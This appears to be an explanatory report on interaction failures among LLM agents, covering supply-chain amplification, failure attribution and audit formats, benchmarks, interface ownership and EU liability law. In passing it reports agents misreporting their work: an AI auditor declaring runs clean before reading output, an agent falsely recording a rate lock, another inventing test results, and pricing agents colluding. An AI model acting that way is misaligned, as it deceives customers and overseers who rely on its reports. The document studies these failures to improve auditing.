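Supply chains provide more direct evidence of amplification. Researchers often study them with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory order from one another with delays. Small changes in customer demand typically become large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), both people and language-model agents do not fully count goods already on the way, as the purchasing agent does in the second row above.

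*AIM-Bench* (2025) measures the effect as the ratio of variability between neighbouring companies, where a value above 1 indicates amplification. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) instead compares each company's orders with customer demand. Four agents running on the same model each managed one company for 12 periods, and orders normally took three periods to arrive. The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand, averaged over three games without a disruption.

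| Who placed the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that passes on each order unchanged | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A textbook stock rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

The agents rarely broke the rules, and the retailers met at least 94% of demand in every game. Much of the amplification came from agents that ordered nothing for several periods and then placed a large order. But amplification along a chain doesn't require an unstable loop. If each of four companies made the swings 50% larger, the swings would be about five times as large at the end of the chain, even if every disturbance eventually died out.

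The exact figures are unreliable. When Amar reran the GPT-6 Luna games that included a fire at the supplier's plant, with the same demand and settings, one supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134. Failed calls to a model can also distort the results, because the software records them as orders for zero units.

The general effect is better established. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical language-model agents showed statistically significant amplification (96 observations). Sharing information, which repairs the interface without changing the models, reduced the variance of orders in all four types of team.

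### Repeated messages

Agents can also get stuck exchanging the same messages without making progress. Such a loop has an effective gain of about 1, since the problem neither grows nor shrinks, and the run may end only when it reaches its length limit.

EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, has a language model look for these loops by comparing the goals, actions and progress of successive rounds. It then looks for the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition, and still attributes the failure to one agent and one step. Like CHIEF's rule for loops, this suits cases where one agent is stuck, but not cases where each agent responded reasonably to the other, because changing either response might then end the loop.

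### The 2010 Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The programs involved were much simpler than language models, but they formed a feedback loop that investigators could study in detail. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets.

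On the day of the 2010 flash crash, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, in an already nervous market. The investor's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes this loop as positive feedback.

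Under this rule, if each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading, including the sale itself, the loop gain was 0.09m. The loop would have been unstable if the gain exceeded 1, which requires m to be above about 11. The actual value of m is hard to establish because other people were selling too, but volume could certainly rise without much real demand. The official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

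The price of the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. The pause interrupted the loop without anyone having to decide which trader was reacting too strongly.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend more use of short pauses. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". It is still reasonable to change the selling program. The same investor had once sold as many contracts using methods that also accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on May 6. That comparison can't isolate the program's effect, because the market was under more stress on May 6.

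### Measuring the gain of a message

This theory is hard to apply to language-model agents mainly because a message in ordinary language has no obvious size. An investigator has to choose a measure, such as the number of units requested, the probability that the next agent makes a payment, or the number of false claims. The measure can differ from one agent to the next because the units cancel out round the loop, but each trip round the loop has to start and end in the same measure. A measure can also miss an effect that matters, as when one agent's urgent tone makes the other order more but the investigator measures only quantities.

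The investigator can then estimate a gain with a perturbation test:

1. Save the state of the system just before one agent acts.
2. Run the agent many times from that state with its original input.
3. Do the same with a small, known change to the input.
4. Divide the change in the average output by the change in the input.

To test the forecasting agent, an investigator might add 100 units to the recorded orders and see how far the average forecast rises. Because forecasts vary randomly, this takes many runs. If their standard deviation is 200 units, 50 runs with the added orders and 50 without would give a standard error of 0.4 for the gain, which is far too large to distinguish a loop gain of 1.08 from 0.99. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 3,200 runs of each kind. A larger change to the input would need fewer runs, but the agent might respond to it differently.

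In a perturbation test, Parks and Alharthi (2026, *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*) added 15 to a number that small Qwen2.5 agents were updating over 12 steps. The final number changed by an average of 238 when the agents worked in a chain, 247 when they discussed and voted on each step, and 444 when a judge combined four agents' answers. These changes are 16 to 30 times the size of the perturbation, but they don't measure gain alone, because the agents' answers were partly random and could have differed without it.

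### What linear analysis misses

Parks and Alharthi also found that ranking the three arrangements by spectral radius gave the wrong order for total error. The chain accumulated about 1.7 times as much error as the others, although its lower spectral radius (1, compared with 10 for the others) suggested that it would be the most stable. A spectral radius describes what happens to an existing disturbance, but the agents also made new mistakes at every step, which the other arrangements reduced by combining several answers. The test is weak evidence against using measured gains, because the researchers based their matrix on who communicated with whom and not on how strongly the agents responded.

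*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of stability methods, makes a related assumption by treating a model's error as a disturbance from outside the loop. This is convenient, but it could be misleading if the loop itself causes the errors, for example by filling an agent's input with repeated complaints.

Linear analysis also can't describe limits and thresholds. The manufacturer's extra order can't grow by 8% forever, because it will eventually run out of budget or warehouse space. The orders may then stay at the limit or swing back. Thresholds matter for an agent that orders nothing until its stock falls below a certain level. If its stock is just above that level, it may not respond to a small disturbance but respond very strongly to a slightly larger one. Its measured gain could therefore be zero, so an investigator should test disturbances of several sizes and from several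 starting points.

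## What an interaction-level finding must contain, and how it can be tested

For a failure caused by one mistake, a developer may need to know only which agent made it and at which step. When a shared budget, handoff format or feedback loop contributes, the developer also needs to know which agents took part, what connected them and which changes would have prevented the failure. Interaction-level findings have no standard format, but the methods discussed so far suggest eight fields.

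### The eight fields

The table fills in the fields for version two of the compensation cap, with invented step numbers and replay results.

| Field | Entry for version two |
|---|---|
| Agents and what joins them | Support, Retention and Billing all draw on one customer's $40 allowance |
| Requirement broken | A customer's total credits must not exceed $40 |
| Conditions | At least two of the agents pay the same customer, and nothing checks the total before a payment |
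| Path through the trace | Support pays $25 at step 3, Retention pays $25 at step 7 and Billing pays $20 at step 12; the total passes $40 at step 7 |
| Joint and single changes | Refusing any one payment leaves the total at $45 or $50; refusing any two leaves it at $20 or $25 |
| Effect size | The run went $30 over the cap. The cap broke in 41 of 50 replays without a check on the total and in 0 of 50 with one, a difference of 82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 67 to 90) |
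| Rival explanations | One agent's limit is too high (ruled out, since no payment exceeds $25); the software paid twice (ruled out by the payment records); the agents would have kept to the cap if their instructions had mentioned it (not yet tested) |
| Repair and retest | The payment software rejects any payment that would take the total past $40; the retest must also confirm that customers with justified complaints still get a remedy |

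The evidence has to cover both single and joint changes. Either refusal alone is enough in version one, but neither is in version two. Both results are reasons to report the agents together.

An investigator doesn't always have to test every combination. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated an agent that handles payment problems while messages arrive late, twice or not at all. Sharma tried repairing single messages first, then pairs, then groups of three, and found a smallest sufficient repair after an average of 2.3 replays per case. Calculating Shapley values took 280 replays but also divided the loss among the messages.

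The effect size applies only to the conditions of the replays. These replays used one customer and one set of models, so they show how well the check works in this case but not how often the company's customers exceed the cap.

Investigators can easily neglect rival explanations once they have a plausible one, and asking several AI judges may not help if they read one another's answers. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents from a failed run vote on which component was at fault. When the agents shared their assessments before voting, they tended to settle on the same component, often the wrong one. When they didn't share them, their votes outperformed a single AI judge in all nine comparisons.

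### EAIR's certificate

The closest existing format is the certificate that Ma and colleagues use in EAIR. It records the boundary where the agents' work meets, the path from the first anomaly, the material violation, the steps cited as evidence and a repair plan.

| Field | In EAIR's certificate? |
|---|---|
| Agents and what joins them | Yes |
| Requirement broken | Yes |
| Conditions | No separate field |
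| Path through the trace | Yes, with quotations |
| Joint and single changes | No |
| Effect size | No, only a severity rating and the auditor's own confidence |
| Rival explanations | No |
| Repair and retest | A repair plan; the retest is a separate stage |

The certificate requires the boundary to do more than carry an error from one agent to another. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it with its source and caveats intact, Ma and colleagues treat this as a lead, not a finding. It could become a finding if a form recorded the figure as verified and this led to a violation. The certificate also requires an actual violation. In three delegation runs, a specialist returned restricted data but the assistant didn't pass it on, so the researchers recorded a process breakdown but no interaction failure.

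The missing fields matter in the run described earlier, in which two agents paid a customer whose credits had already reached the $40 cap. That run resembles version two. Its five payments of $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15 totaled $65. Refusing any one payment would have left the total at $45 or more, but refusing two would have kept it within the cap for seven of the ten possible pairs.

Ma and colleagues classify this run as an interaction failure because the breach depended on payments from several roles. That is reasonable, but a serious rival explanation is that the failure may be due to the two agents that paid despite seeing the total, since refusing only the last two payments would have kept the total at exactly $40. An investigator could test this by rerunning both agents with the cap in their instructions. If they then stopped paying, the company would have two possible repairs to compare.

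### How well an AI auditor produced such reports

Ma and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 100 recorded runs, 20 from each of their five workflows. Of these runs, 44 contained the failure that their workflow was designed to produce. The auditor could read the messages, tool results and company documents, but not the program code or the labels for the experiment.

A citation resolves if the cited step exists, its link to other steps is consistent, and the quoted words appear exactly in that step. The table counts only findings whose citations all resolve.

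| Auditor and format | Target failures: runs reported as risky (of 44) | Other runs with a finding (of 56) | Findings with resolvable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, certificate | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, certificate | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, certificate | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, certificate | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 44 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

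The certificate made GPT-5.6 Sol's reports much easier to check but didn't help it detect more of the target failures. With a short free-text prompt, it also reported a risk in all 44 runs, although the counting program missed one report because of an unusual heading. Part of the improvement in citations came from the procedure itself, since auditors using the certificate could run the citation check before submitting.

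A report can be valid even if the agent did not really investigate. For example, Grok 4.20 Reasoning often issued commands to inspect a run, then reported that the run was clean before the output arrived.

GPT-5.6 Sol reported a finding in 33 other runs, and not all of these findings are false alarms, because a run can avoid its target failure and still contain another. Sixteen of the runs came from the contract-review workflow, which routinely lost the reviewer's identity. In another run, an agent that could not change accounts recorded that it had granted a customer a $49.99 rate lock. Other agents then told the customer that this and other concessions were in place, although no record showed that anyone had made the changes.

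The best evidence on how many extra findings concern interactions comes from the 100 runs after the repairs, in which the auditor filed 30 findings beyond the target failures. The researchers judged that 14 were other interaction risks, 14 were operational failures and 2 had no established effect. These are the researchers' own judgements, but they suggest that a company should expect to sort through many findings that are not interaction risks.

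The auditor also examined 100 outside traces from seven agent frameworks, taken from the MAST collection. It filed one finding on each of 29 traces and none on the other 71, and all 95 pieces of evidence resolved. In one trace, an agent included the output it expected from a test it hadn't run. The planner treated this as a real result and declared the software patch verified.

This test shows that the method can handle logs from other systems. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers didn't compare the findings with the collection's labels or have experts search the traces for missed failures.

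### Why a resolvable citation does not establish a cause

A report could state that Billing's $20 payment caused the breach in version two and quote all three payments correctly. Every citation would resolve, but if "caused" means that the breach wouldn't have happened without the payment, the claim would be wrong, because the customer would still have received $50.

EAIR therefore also requires an assessment of whether the cited steps support the claim. This is a sensible safeguard, but an assessor who only reads the trace may draw conclusions that the records don't justify. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, tested how often a language model does this. Han's method allows three verdicts on whether a system broke one of its rules for handling information:

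- **Supported:** every possible run that fits the records breaks the rule.
- **Ruled out:** no run that fits the records breaks it.
- **Unknown:** the records fit both kinds of run.

Han removed the decisive records from 768 sets of evidence, so that the correct verdict was "unknown". With a generic prompt, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of them. With a prompt that explained what evidence each verdict required, it did so in 53 of 533 valid answers. But the model often ran out of space with this second prompt and gave valid answers for only 78% of all the evidence sets in the study.

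The improved prompt also worked less well on another system. Removing irrelevant records shouldn't change a verdict, and on Han's own benchmark it never did in 287 valid comparisons. On a workflow that other developers had built, the verdict stayed the same in only 13 of 28. The tasks also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing systems, but a company should test an AI auditor on its own system before relying on it.

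Clear evidence that a rule was broken doesn't establish that the violation affected the outcome. In 72 runs, Han broke the rule for admitting evidence, for example by counting two copies of one news story as independent reports. The system still gave the correct answer in 43 of them, in at least one case because a later agent noticed the duplication.

To find out whether a broken rule matters, Han freezes a run just before the rule applies and continues it in three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. The earlier messages are identical in all three, so they can't explain a difference in the outcome. The three versions can still diverge by chance after that point, so an investigator may need to repeat each one.

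### What to record

Existing traces rarely contain enough information to support an interaction-level finding. Han examined 156 multi-agent traces from TraceElephant, which records agents' inputs as well as their outputs. None was enough to establish a violation of any of the study's four kinds of rule, which cover delivering information, admitting evidence, maintaining shared records and carrying out decisions.

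| What to record | What an investigator could check in the cap example |
|---|---|
| Each version of a message or shared record, and who read it | Whether Retention read the total before or after Support's payment |
| Permissions at the time of each action | Whether each payment was within the agent's limit |
| Shared state before and after each change | How much of the $40 remained |
| When each action began and took effect | Whether two payments overlapped |
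| Company rules, including documents nobody opened | Whether the cap was available to the agents |
| Models, settings, tool results and saved states | Whether a changed run still exceeds the cap |

Some of these records also help with ordinary attribution. In a test from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, an AI judge given the full trace found the labelled step in 30% of failures. Accuracy fell to 23% without information on how the system was set up, to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without either.

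A gap in the log can easily look like an event that never happened. If the software didn't record what Retention received, an investigator can't conclude that Retention never received the total. EAIR reduces this risk by checking, before an audit, that each record includes all the company's policies, every stage of the workflow, the final outputs and everything cited elsewhere in the record.

When the parties may later dispute who was responsible, they also need to know that nobody has altered the log. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system then stores the messages so that later changes can be detected. Its guarantees assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. In the cap example, the agents influence one another through the customer's total, so the company would also have to record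 every change to that total.

An investigator can replay a run exactly with fixed versions of the models and tools, the same random settings and, in Du and Chen's set-up, a server that handles one replay at a time. Processing several requests together can change how numbers round and so change a model's output. With a commercial model that runs on someone else's servers, an investigator usually has to repeat the run many times instead and report a confidence interval.

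A replay should also avoid giving an agent the answer. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that reruns a suspected step with a correction but withholds the AI judge's reasoning and anything from the scoring system. Otherwise, the rerun might succeed because the agent was given information about the correct answer, not because the correction fixed the original fault.

### Building a benchmark with interaction labels

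Researchers could plant joint causes of failure and test whether attribution methods find them, because natural failures may include too few examples. In 5.6% of Sharma's simulated cases where faulty messages caused losses, repairing any single message made no difference, but repairing several did. At that rate, which may not hold elsewhere, a collection of 200 failures would contain only about 11 such cases.

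A benchmark could be built in five steps:

1. Choose a workflow that normally succeeds and has a requirement that software can check, such as a cap on credits.
2. Plant joint failures of several kinds, including some that need every change, some in which any one is enough, and some like version two, in which any two of three are enough.
3. Rerun each failure with different combinations of changes, and store all the smallest sets that prevent it, along with the channel, rule or loop that joins the agents.
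4. Add controls, including runs with one faulty agent, runs in which nobody was at fault, and harmless anomalies.
5. Keep the labels out of the trace and score each answer by its overlap with the labels and by whether the proposed repair works.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using a control structure from STPA to choose where to plant faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults between agents and the tools or other agents they call, and stores the labels separately. These methods suit delays and misdirected messages. A failure like the cap breach can occur without an injected error if the permissions together allow too much.

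The controls are essential because without them a method could score well by always reporting an interaction. Harmless anomalies matter too. An early version of Sharma's benchmark had none, and a rule that named the earliest faulty message scored 100% on it. Runs with no culprit show whether a method can decline to blame anyone. In Du and Chen's tests on accidents of this kind, language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

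A simple overlap score divides the number of items shared by the answer and a correct set by the number of items in either. The benchmark would compare the answer with every correct set and keep the highest score. In version two, the correct sets are the three pairs of payments.

| Payments the method would refuse | Overlap score | Cap holds? | Customer gets a credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support's | 1/2 | No | Yes |
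| Support's and Retention's | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 2/3 | Yes | No |

The table shows why overlap isn't enough. Refusing Support's payment gets half the points but doesn't prevent the breach, while refusing all three prevents it but leaves the customer with nothing. The benchmark should therefore also apply each method's proposed repair to new customers and measure both breaches and completed work. EAIR similarly requires an accepted repair to retain at least 95% of the workflow's original usefulness.

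### Whether such a benchmark exists

Several benchmarks from 2026 have some of these features, but none has all of them.

| Benchmark | What it plants | What the labels name | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalLoss-Fin | One or two faulty messages, or an agent's own error | The faulty messages, or the agent | Language models and interacting agents |
| CulpaBench, from Du and Chen | Accidents with shared causes, omissions or no culprit | Each party's degree of responsibility | What joins the parties |
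| BLAME, from *POIROT* | Single and compound faults | Every faulty component | Couplings between working components |
| Han's benchmark | One broken rule at a time | The broken rule | Joint failures |
| EAIR's workflows | Conditions in which permitted actions can break a shared rule | Whether the failure occurred | Tested sets of changes |

CausalLoss-Fin comes closest to the joint labels described above. In 126 of its 545 cases, two faults cause a loss only together, and in another 70 either fault is enough. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in every case that needed both faults, but in none where either was enough. Searching for the smallest sufficient set succeeded in all of these cases. However, the agents follow fixed rules, so every replay is exact, which makes the search much easier than it would be with language models.

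Du and Chen's method matched CulpaBench's labels perfectly. This is useful as a check on the software but is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the labels and the method use much the same definition of responsibility. The labels also depend on which duties each agent has. Changing only the standard of duty changed who was culpable in about 70% of cases, so a benchmark that scores culpability needs to include the agents' duties with its labels.

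MP-Bench also accepts several answers, but its labels record differences of opinion among experts, not sets of changes that work together.

EAIR's customer-credit workflow would be a good starting point for a fuller benchmark, because its payment records already show whether each run exceeded the cap. Five service agents can each pay a customer once, so there are at most 32 combinations of payments. If the other payments stay fixed, researchers can find the smallest sets to refuse by simple addition. If later agents can respond to a refusal, researchers would have to rerun each combination many times.

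## Who must own and repair the interfaces between agents

Investigators can conclude that the handoff form between Support and Retention needs repair even if nobody is responsible for repairing it. If Support filled in the form correctly and Retention read it correctly, the teams that run them can each rightly say that their own agent made no mistake, and neither team changes the form.

### Monitoring, repair and compensation

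When an interface causes harm, someone has to notice it, someone has to change the interface, and someone may have to pay whoever was harmed. One party can hold all three duties, but each has different requirements.

Suppose an employee's assistant asks an HR agent a question and gets back a colleague's performance rating because the message didn't include the employee's permissions.

| Duty | What it requires | Who might hold it here |
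|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Access to records from both agents | The security team |
| Repair | Authority over the message format and both agents | The team that runs the company's agent software |
| Compensate | Money, and a reason to be the one who pays | The company |

Making the same party find failures and pay for them can backfire. If the security team's budget had to cover every leak it found, the team would have a reason to look less carefully. A party that has to pay but can't change the interface can only buy insurance or stop using the agents.

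### Within one organisation

Reid and colleagues assume in their 2025 guide that one organisation controls how all its agents are set up. That control makes a repair possible but doesn't settle who should make it, and the guide leaves each organisation to decide how to treat risks. In one of its examples, an HR agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. Each agent probably has an owner, but there may be no one responsible for the handoffs between them.

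*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls for someone to be answerable for each agent, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails that constrain it. It also suggests attaching accountability to roles chosen in advance, such as the owner of a system or a control, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor after a failure.

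A natural extension is to name one person for each handoff, each shared limit and each feedback loop.

| Interface | Possible owner | What the owner must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Form that passes customers from Support to Retention | Head of customer service | The form's fields and both agents' instructions |
| $40 cap on a customer's credits | Head of payments | The payment software and each agent's limit |
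| Loop between forecasts and orders | Head of planning | How strongly each agent responds to the other |

Owners need authority over both sides of an interface, even when changing one side would be enough. In the manufacturer's loop, the procurement team could stabilise orders by cutting its agent's gain from 1.2 to 1.1. But if the forecasting team later raised its own agent's gain from 0.9 to 1.0, the loop gain would be 1.1, above the original 1.08. Both teams could miss this, because each would have tested only its own agent.

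The obvious owner of an interface is the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both sides. For a handoff between HR and finance, that may be the chief executive, who is unlikely to have time to maintain a form. The company then has to give one department limited authority over part of the other's agent, which the other department may resent. Choosing an owner for a shared limit is usually easier, because the team that runs the shared component can own it, as the payment team can for the cap.

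A company can start by naming an owner for each resource its agents share, since naming one for every pair of agents would be excessive. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately across business functions. The agents more often interact through shared documents, calendars or code, which are easy to leave off a list of interfaces because nobody designed them to be interfaces.

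An owner also needs the power to act quickly. The 2026 report lists powers that human reviewers should have, including stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to a tool and undoing an action. Without these powers, a reviewer can approve the agents' work but can't meaningfully intervene, and an interface owner would mainly be someone to blame.

Someone other than the owner should check that the repair works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code that has developers of general-purpose AI models assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with three customer-service agents hardly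 needs four roles, but it could easily have one person own the cap and another test it.

The main drawback of interface owners is that they slow down changes. Retention's team could no longer replace the agent's model or rewrite its instructions without telling the owners of every interface it uses. The delay is probably worthwhile for an interface that controls payments or private data, but it may not be for a form that passes on customers' names.

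### Between organisations

When agents belong to different companies, usually nobody has authority over both sides. Reid and colleagues call the arrangement federated governance if the companies have accepted common rules, whether they wrote the rules together or a marketplace set them. The rules consist of an agreement, which binds the companies, and shared infrastructure, which carries and constrains the agents' actions.

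| Who acts | Monitoring | Prevention and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each company | Logs and reviews its own agents | Limits its agents' permissions and has people review major commitments |
| The parties to the agreement | Report incidents to one another and test their agents together | Define shared terms, usage limits and standards of conduct |
| The operator of the infrastructure | Watches for patterns across all the agents | Enforces message formats, quotas and delays |

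The agreement can also divide liability and set out how to resolve disputes.

In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent interprets this as 18 bags on March 7, and the supplier's agent interprets it as 18 crates on July 3. Both agents used the required format, so enforcing it more strictly wouldn't help. The parties to the agreement have to define the units and whether the day or the month comes first.

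In a second example, repair and compensation are handled separately. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer has to repair its own permission system, but the practical way for it to try to recover the money is through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could also add a cooling-off period, which would protect buyers whose permission systems have similar faults.

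Reid and colleagues argue that the shared rules must enforce limits on any limited resource that several companies' agents use, and must make monitoring for collusion compulsory, because companies can't be relied on to do either voluntarily. A company that restrains its own agents may lose out to the others. If pricing agents learn to keep prices high without communicating, their owners profit at customers' expense.

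A company's system can come to include agents the company doesn't control without the company noticing. This happens when a customer contacts support through a personal AI agent, which may never have accepted any rules. Where no common rules exist, the company can restrict its own agents and treat all others as untrusted, but it can't repair anything outside its own agents. For example, no single operator could stop a failure from spreading through several public registries of tools. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's agents to contain such a failure.

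The Australian report is a guide to these gaps and has no legal force. It identifies who could act in each case, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't represent government policy.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

Reid and colleagues cite international aviation as an example of common rules that work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation, sets a shared framework. A gap in this framework contributed to a collision in 2002.

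On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a Swiss controller who had noticed the danger late told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed its computer, the Russian crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

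Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The danger came from mixing the two, and the controller couldn't see what the computers had advised. The report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, listed the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's descent against the computer's advice as immediate causes. Its systemic causes included incomplete and partly contradictory rules on the collision-avoidance equipment. The Russian crew's manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions.

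No single airline could have repaired this properly. If one airline told its pilots to obey the computer and another told its pilots to obey the controller, the same conflict could recur whenever their aircraft met. The BFU therefore sent a recommendation to ICAO three months after the accident, well before it finished its report. ICAO later stated explicitly in its procedures that pilots must follow the computer even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when one of the aircraft doesn't comply.

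Some parts of the system weren't working as intended at Überlingen. The controller was handling two workstations alone while colleagues rested, and maintenance had disabled some of the usual equipment. The rule for ranking conflicting instructions was still worth repairing, because controllers will sometimes be late for other reasons. Companies need a similar rule if an agent can receive conflicting instructions from an orchestrator and a safety program, and whoever owns the rule must have authority over both.

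### What European law requires

Three recent EU laws cover parts of the problem. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Monitoring | Repair | Compensation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers monitor high-risk systems, including their interactions with other AI systems where relevant | Providers correct high-risk systems that break the rules | None | In force, with the high-risk duties postponed |
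| Product Liability Directive | No duty | No direct duty, but missing safety updates can create liability | Manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm | Covers products first sold or used after December 8, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report exploited security flaws and severe incidents | Duties to fix flaws start in December 2027 | None | Reporting since September 11, 2026 |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments in force since July 27, 2026. They require the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or other component to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

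If another company takes over as provider, for example by turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These rules would help an investigator learn how a supplied agent behaves. But they cover what one company supplies to another, so they probably don't apply to two independent companies whose agents only trade with each other. The agents in the compensation cap example probably aren't high-risk anyway. Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act in August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but the high-risk duties come later. Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the provisional agreement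 gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act, 16 months later than planned.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation and treats software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A claimant must show that a defective product caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

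Suppose a company sells a home heating system with two agents from different suppliers. One saves energy by turning the heating down at night, and the other saves water by closing a valve that lets warm water circulate through the pipes. Each follows the heating company's instructions. On a cold night both agents act at once, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the flat's owner faces €8,000 of damage.

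The directive deals with this quite well:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The heating system can therefore be defective although each agent worked as specified.
- The heating company is liable for the system, including any defective component that it integrated.
- A supplier isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the system's design or from the heating company's instructions.
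- If more than one company is liable, each can be liable for the full €8,000. Whichever one pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law.

In effect, the directive makes the company that combines the agents responsible for how they interact. To help the owner of the flat prove a claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

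If two agents from separate companies meet online, no company has combined them, so a claimant under the directive has to show that at least one of the products was defective. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, loss of private data, and the losses that follow from these. A company whose agents exceeded its own cap couldn't claim, and neither could a customer who had only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

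Such losses fall mainly under contracts and national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the idea, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines that apply whether or not anyone has claimed compensation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A similar rule for harmful interactions between agents would be useful, since the Act covers security and probably wouldn't apply to a case such as three individually permitted payments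 that together exceed a cap.

### Who maintains the protocols

Many interfaces between companies rely on a public protocol. The Linux Foundation, an open-source non-profit, hosts A2A, which connects agents to one another. Anthropic created MCP, which connects agents to tools, and in December 2025 transferred it to a new fund within the same foundation.

The maintainers fix problems and publish new versions, but they don't accept a legal duty to do so. They release the protocols under standard open-source licences, which supply the material "as is" and exclude liability for damage where the law allows. A company that needs a field that A2A lacks can propose it or write an extension, but it can't oblige the maintainers to fix the protocol.

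European law largely reflects this position. The AI Act's rule on written agreements exempts tools and components that suppliers make public under an open-source licence, apart from general-purpose AI models. The Product Liability Directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

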